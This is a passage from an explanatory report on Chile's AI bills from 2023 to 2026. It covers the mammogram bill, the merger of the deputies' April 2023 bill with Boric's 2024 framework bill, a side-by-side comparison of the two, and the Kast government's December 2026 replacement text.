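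Boletín 17795-19, a later bill filed on 21 August 2025, would address this problem by giving everyone an exclusive right to control realistic digital imitations of their image, body and voice. The Chamber approved it in general in July 2026 with 128 votes, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). It is a new bill with its own core idea and does not descend from any of the 2023 motions.

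### Mammograms: Boletín 16387-19

The *Proyecto de ley que permite el uso de inteligencia artificial* (October 2023) deals with mammograms rather than crime. A single article allows an AI method to analyse them to detect malignant lesions in breast tissue.

Screening coverage in the public health network was only 35% in 2022, with 223,130 mammograms, 144,658 of them for women aged 50 to 69, the age range for screening. The sponsors wanted to screen women every year instead of every three years and to include other age groups. Their main argument was that Chile had too few radiologists to read so many images, and that women in isolated areas had particular trouble getting a doctor to look at theirs.

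AI could plausibly reduce radiologists' workload, but it would not by itself lead more women to get mammograms. The bill's sponsors named persuading women to attend as one of the greatest challenges. Their bill does not fund more mammograms or require annual ones.

They cited as evidence a 2023 trial in *The Lancet Oncology* that compared the usual reading of mammograms by two radiologists with reading supported by AI. They concluded that AI was reliable as a complement to radiologists and greatly reduced their workload. The article they drafted goes beyond this evidence because it does not require a radiologist, so a clinic could rely on it to let software issue the result alone.

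The preamble describes a safer arrangement, in which the software sends suspicious images to a central team of certified radiologists. Even then, if the software passes an image of a tumour as normal and no doctor looks at it, nobody discovers the mistake until the woman falls ill or has another examination. The bill sets no standard of accuracy, does not require anyone to tell the patient, and does not specify who is responsible for a missed cancer.

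It is also unclear what the permission would have changed. The sponsors named no law that prohibited AI from analysing mammograms, and they said that a system for doing so already existed. If Congress had also passed the April bill, a hospital would still have needed authorisation for the software, because the mammogram bill contains no exemption from that requirement.

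## The 2024 government bill and the merger

While deputies were still hearing witnesses on the April 2023 bill, the Senate's Future Challenges Committee set up working groups on AI, which met from September to November 2023. Accounts of their size differ. Science minister Aisén Etcheverry reported five groups and more than 100 specialists in her slides, *Proyecto de ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*. President Gabriel Boric reported more than 120 people, from philosophers to database experts, in *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), the message that introduced the government bill. Another count gives six groups and over 70 people.

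According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the groups broadly agreed that Chile should legislate on the fundamental principles of AI. But the Senate committee thought the country was not ready for a framework law, and wanted Congress to look first for existing laws that AI had made outdated. The government nevertheless proposed a framework law about six months later.

### What the government credited to Congress

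Boric sent Boletín 16821-19 to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024, with the backing of 11 ministries. The choice of chamber mattered to the deputies, because Congress could not have merged their bill with one that started in the Senate.

In the message, Boric named the senators' working groups as one of the bill's antecedents. He also named the Chamber committee's work throughout 2023 and linked it to the April bill, which he cited by number. Etcheverry listed both in her slides of 31 May and wrote that the government had considered them in the bill and in its AI policy.

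No further influence from the deputies' text is documented, and neither Boric nor Etcheverry traced any article of the government bill to it. Boric was more specific about foreign sources, saying that the definition of AI came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and that the approach to risk was similar to that of the EU's AI Act.

### The two bills compared

The table compares the April 2023 bill with the government bill as Boric first sent it. The last column shows which features the two bills share only because both drew on the EU.

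| | April 2023 bill | Government bill of May 2024 | Shared through the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software made with any of a list of techniques | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | No: the list is from the EU draft, the other wording from the OECD |
| Risk categories | Unacceptable and high, with disclosure duties at any level | Unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk | Yes |
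| Banned systems | Four types | Seven types | Yes, for the most part |
| High-risk uses | Eleven in the law, plus anything equally risky | A list in a ministry regulation, updated at least every two years | Partly |
| Before launch | Prior authorisation for everyone | Self-classification, using the ministry's list | No: only the government bill follows the EU |
| Body in charge | National AI Commission, without members or budget | Data protection agency, with an unpaid advisory council | No |
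| Test environments | None | Public bodies may create them | No: only the government bill follows the EU |
| Small firms | No special treatment | Priority in test environments, training, possibly lighter standards | No: only the government bill follows the EU |
| Serious incidents | Duty to report, then suspension for everyone | Anyone may report; the operator must tell affected people within 72 hours | Only the core of the definition |
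| Fines | 200 UTM, or 400 for hiding an incident or giving false information | Up to 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 UTM, by gravity | No |
| Prison | Five years and one day to ten years, for banned systems | None | No |

The rows marked "yes" are not evidence that the deputies influenced the government's bill, because the government could have taken those features directly from the EU. A better sign of influence would be something that both Chilean bills have and the EU lacks. The closest candidate is the advisory council. Like the National AI Commission in the deputies' earlier draft, the government's 15-member council would have been unpaid and chaired by the science minister. But the council could only give advice, and a government that wanted experts without paying salaries might easily have thought of this by itself.

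The government also avoided several faults that witnesses had found in the April bill. Its bill exempted research, testing and development before launch, except for tests in real conditions, so Acuña's student could have finished a project without breaking the law. It also exempted private use. The ministry may have learned of these problems from the hearings, but it may also have taken the exemptions from the EU's final act, which has similar ones.

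The government had an advantage in enforcement because Boric, unlike the deputies, could give a public agency new powers. He chose the data protection agency, reasoning that every AI system runs on data, although Congress was still debating the law that would create the agency.

### The CV tool under the government bill

Under the 2024 bill, the Santiago firm could have built and trained its CV-screening tool without permission. Before selling it, the firm would have checked whether hiring was on the ministry's list of high-risk uses. If it was, the firm would have needed continuous risk assessment, suitable data, clear documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The supermarket would have had to monitor the tool while using it. Retraining the tool would not have required a new application.

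The agency could have demanded the firm's documents at any time and fined it up to 10,000 UTM for breaching the high-risk rules. At the October 2026 value, that is 721,510,000 pesos, or 50 times the ordinary fine in the April bill. In setting the fine, the agency would have had to consider the firm's size, the harm and the firm's efforts to repair it. A rejected applicant would still have had to suspect the software first, but she could then have complained to the agency, which the April bill did not provide for, and sued for damages if she could prove fault.

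This arrangement places a much lighter burden on the firm, but it depends on honest classification and on an agency with enough staff to check it. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, one witness told the Chamber that the bill gave the agency broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget.

The government bill required every operator to respect eight general principles, such as non-discrimination and human oversight, but its list of punishable breaches did not include violating them. The list also left out failing to tell people about a serious incident. Limited-risk systems only had to "endeavour" to inform people that they were dealing with a machine, while the April bill required developers, providers and users to guarantee that people were told.

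The government bill was also weaker on police face recognition. It banned only live recognition, and it exempted public-security bodies and prosecutors who were preventing, investigating or punishing crimes. Unlike the deputies' exceptions, this exemption did not itself require a court order.

### The merger

The two bills were merged into one file between 7 May and 1 August 2024. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Ficha Legislativa* (2024), a summary sheet updated on 1 August, lists them as merged. Corte Suprema's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024), the Supreme Court's opinion of 21 June, cites only the government bill, but this doesn't narrow the dates because the Chamber had asked for the opinion on 8 May.

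The summary sheet doesn't list the vote or who requested the merger. But the proposal had to come from the committee, and Aedo, one of the April bill's sponsors, still chaired it. The committee seems unlikely to have merged the bills against its chair's wishes.

The sponsors also stood to gain from the merger, because their motion now came under the simple urgency that the President renewed on the government bill on 10 July. But the urgency had little immediate effect. At the start of August, the merged bill was not on the committee's agenda for its coming sessions.

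The wording of the merged text suggests that the government bill served as its base. The first article, as Amunátegui and colleagues quote it from the version that reached the Senate, repeats the government's aim of promoting the "creation, development, innovation and implementation" of AI. The April bill's first article instead listed development, marketing, distribution and use. The merged article also aims to regulate AI and provide a legal framework, which is closer to the deputies' opening, but these phrases are too common in legislation to prove borrowing.

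### The Chamber's version

The Chamber passed the merged bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Any attempt by a sponsor to restore prior authorisation failed.

By December 2025, the bill had shrunk from 32 permanent articles in ten titles to 18 in six, according to Amunátegui and colleagues. The government had proposed amendments to its own bill on five occasions. The advisory council, the part of the government bill that most resembled the deputies' Commission, was removed during this stage.

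The government's proposed copyright exception was also removed. It would have let people extract and analyse large volumes of protected works, for example to train AI, as long as this was not a disguised way of exploiting them. According to a statement by SCD, a Chilean authors' society, the exception was first narrowed to research and non-profit purposes, then dropped after the relevant committee unanimously rejected it. Radio Nuevo Mundo published the statement in *SCD sobre el nuevo artículo que modifica la ley de propiedad intelectual* (May 2026), when SCD was opposing a similar new proposal.

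Many critics thought the remaining text still relied too much on Europe. Amunátegui and colleagues compared a framework law on AI to a framework law on electricity or mathematics. They argued that AI's risks depend on the setting because it has so many uses. A customer service chatbot, for example, raises questions of consumer law, while a surgical tool raises questions of medical liability. They wanted Congress to amend each sector's laws and leave enforcement to regulators who already knew the field. They also proposed replacing the risk categories with technical standards for building models.

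Their example is a weak objection to the bill, because the bill also classifies AI by use and could treat the chatbot and the surgical tool differently. One witness raised a stronger objection before the Chamber, that a single model can serve many purposes. A company that sells a general model may not know whether its customers will use it to write advertisements or to rank job applicants. Sectoral laws would avoid some of this difficulty by placing the duty on the hospital or employer, but Congress would have to find and amend each of those laws.

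Amunátegui and colleagues proposed stricter rules for the state. They wanted public bodies to record the AI they use and to obtain an audit before spending money on a system that could affect people's rights or benefits. People would also be entitled to an understandable explanation of a decision about them. This part of the plan addresses a problem Hermosilla had described to deputies in 2023, the opacity of many public algorithms.

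### A new government changes the model

José Antonio Kast's government took over the bill in 2026. At the end of August it announced an amendment to replace the whole text, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous" and objected that it followed a European model of preventing risks and banning uses. She preferred the United States and Singapore as models, associating them with investment and innovation. Singapore has no general AI law and relies on rules for finance and personal data, plus guidance and a voluntary testing framework.

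Lincolao wanted a more flexible law without risk categories. In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she said the government wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation at every level, and that a country that only observes is a passenger. She also called the choice between innovation and safety a false one.

Experts who spoke to Corvalán in September warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. The case for keeping the categories, according to the Senate's explanation of the existing bill, is that they match obligations to possible harm. A company whose software recommends songs would have little to do, while one whose software selects employees would have to take precautions before anyone was harmed.

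Lincolao's draft also drew technical, legal and fiscal objections within the government, from the President's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that handles relations with Congress, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute was over 100% accelerated depreciation for technology firms. This tax break lets a firm deduct the full cost of an investment at once instead of over several years, so the state collects less at first.

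These objections may explain why the amendment was late. The Senate's Future Challenges Committee waited for it, but the government had still not filed it when the committee unanimously approved the bill in general in November. The committee's five members, Senators Edwards, Cicardini, Celis, Cruz-Coke and Ossandón, knew that a replacement was coming, so the vote was hardly an endorsement of the European model. They provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, CNN Chile reported.

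The government filed its text that day. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes it as an enabling framework law that would let people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. The text focuses on the state's role and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. The tax incentives and the use of protected works remain open for debate, though senators can't add the incentives on their own.

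The amendment has much in common with what Amunátegui and colleagues had recommended a year earlier, especially its reliance on sectoral laws. As with the deputies and Boric, the resemblance doesn't prove that the government took the ideas from their recommendations.

Leaving penalties to other laws could work well where those laws are strong. The financial regulator can supervise credit scoring, and the data protection law that Congress passed in 2024 could help the rejected job applicant if the agency enforces it properly. The approach is riskier for uses that no existing law clearly forbids. Boric's bill would have banned software that infers employees' emotions at work. Without that ban, an employee would have to find another law that the software breaks.

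### What is left of the April 2023 bill

In November 2026 the merged file still had the April bill's number and title, including the reference to robotics. Corvalán's article therefore treats the file as a 2023 initiative, while T13 calls it Boric's bill.

Some of the rules before the Senate committee also resembled those in the deputies' April bill. The text restricted live face recognition in public places and banned social scoring and harmful manipulation. It placed stricter duties on AI in education, employment, health and public order, although the April bill had not listed health as a high-risk field. All these rules were in the government bill or followed from its categories, so the deputies had little to do with keeping them in the text. The fines of up to 20,000 UTM came only from the government bill.

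The amendment of 4 December would remove the risk categories shared by the two original bills. It would also let anyone develop or use AI without the state's permission, the opposite of article 6 of the April bill. If the Senate approves the amendment, the text will return to the Chamber.
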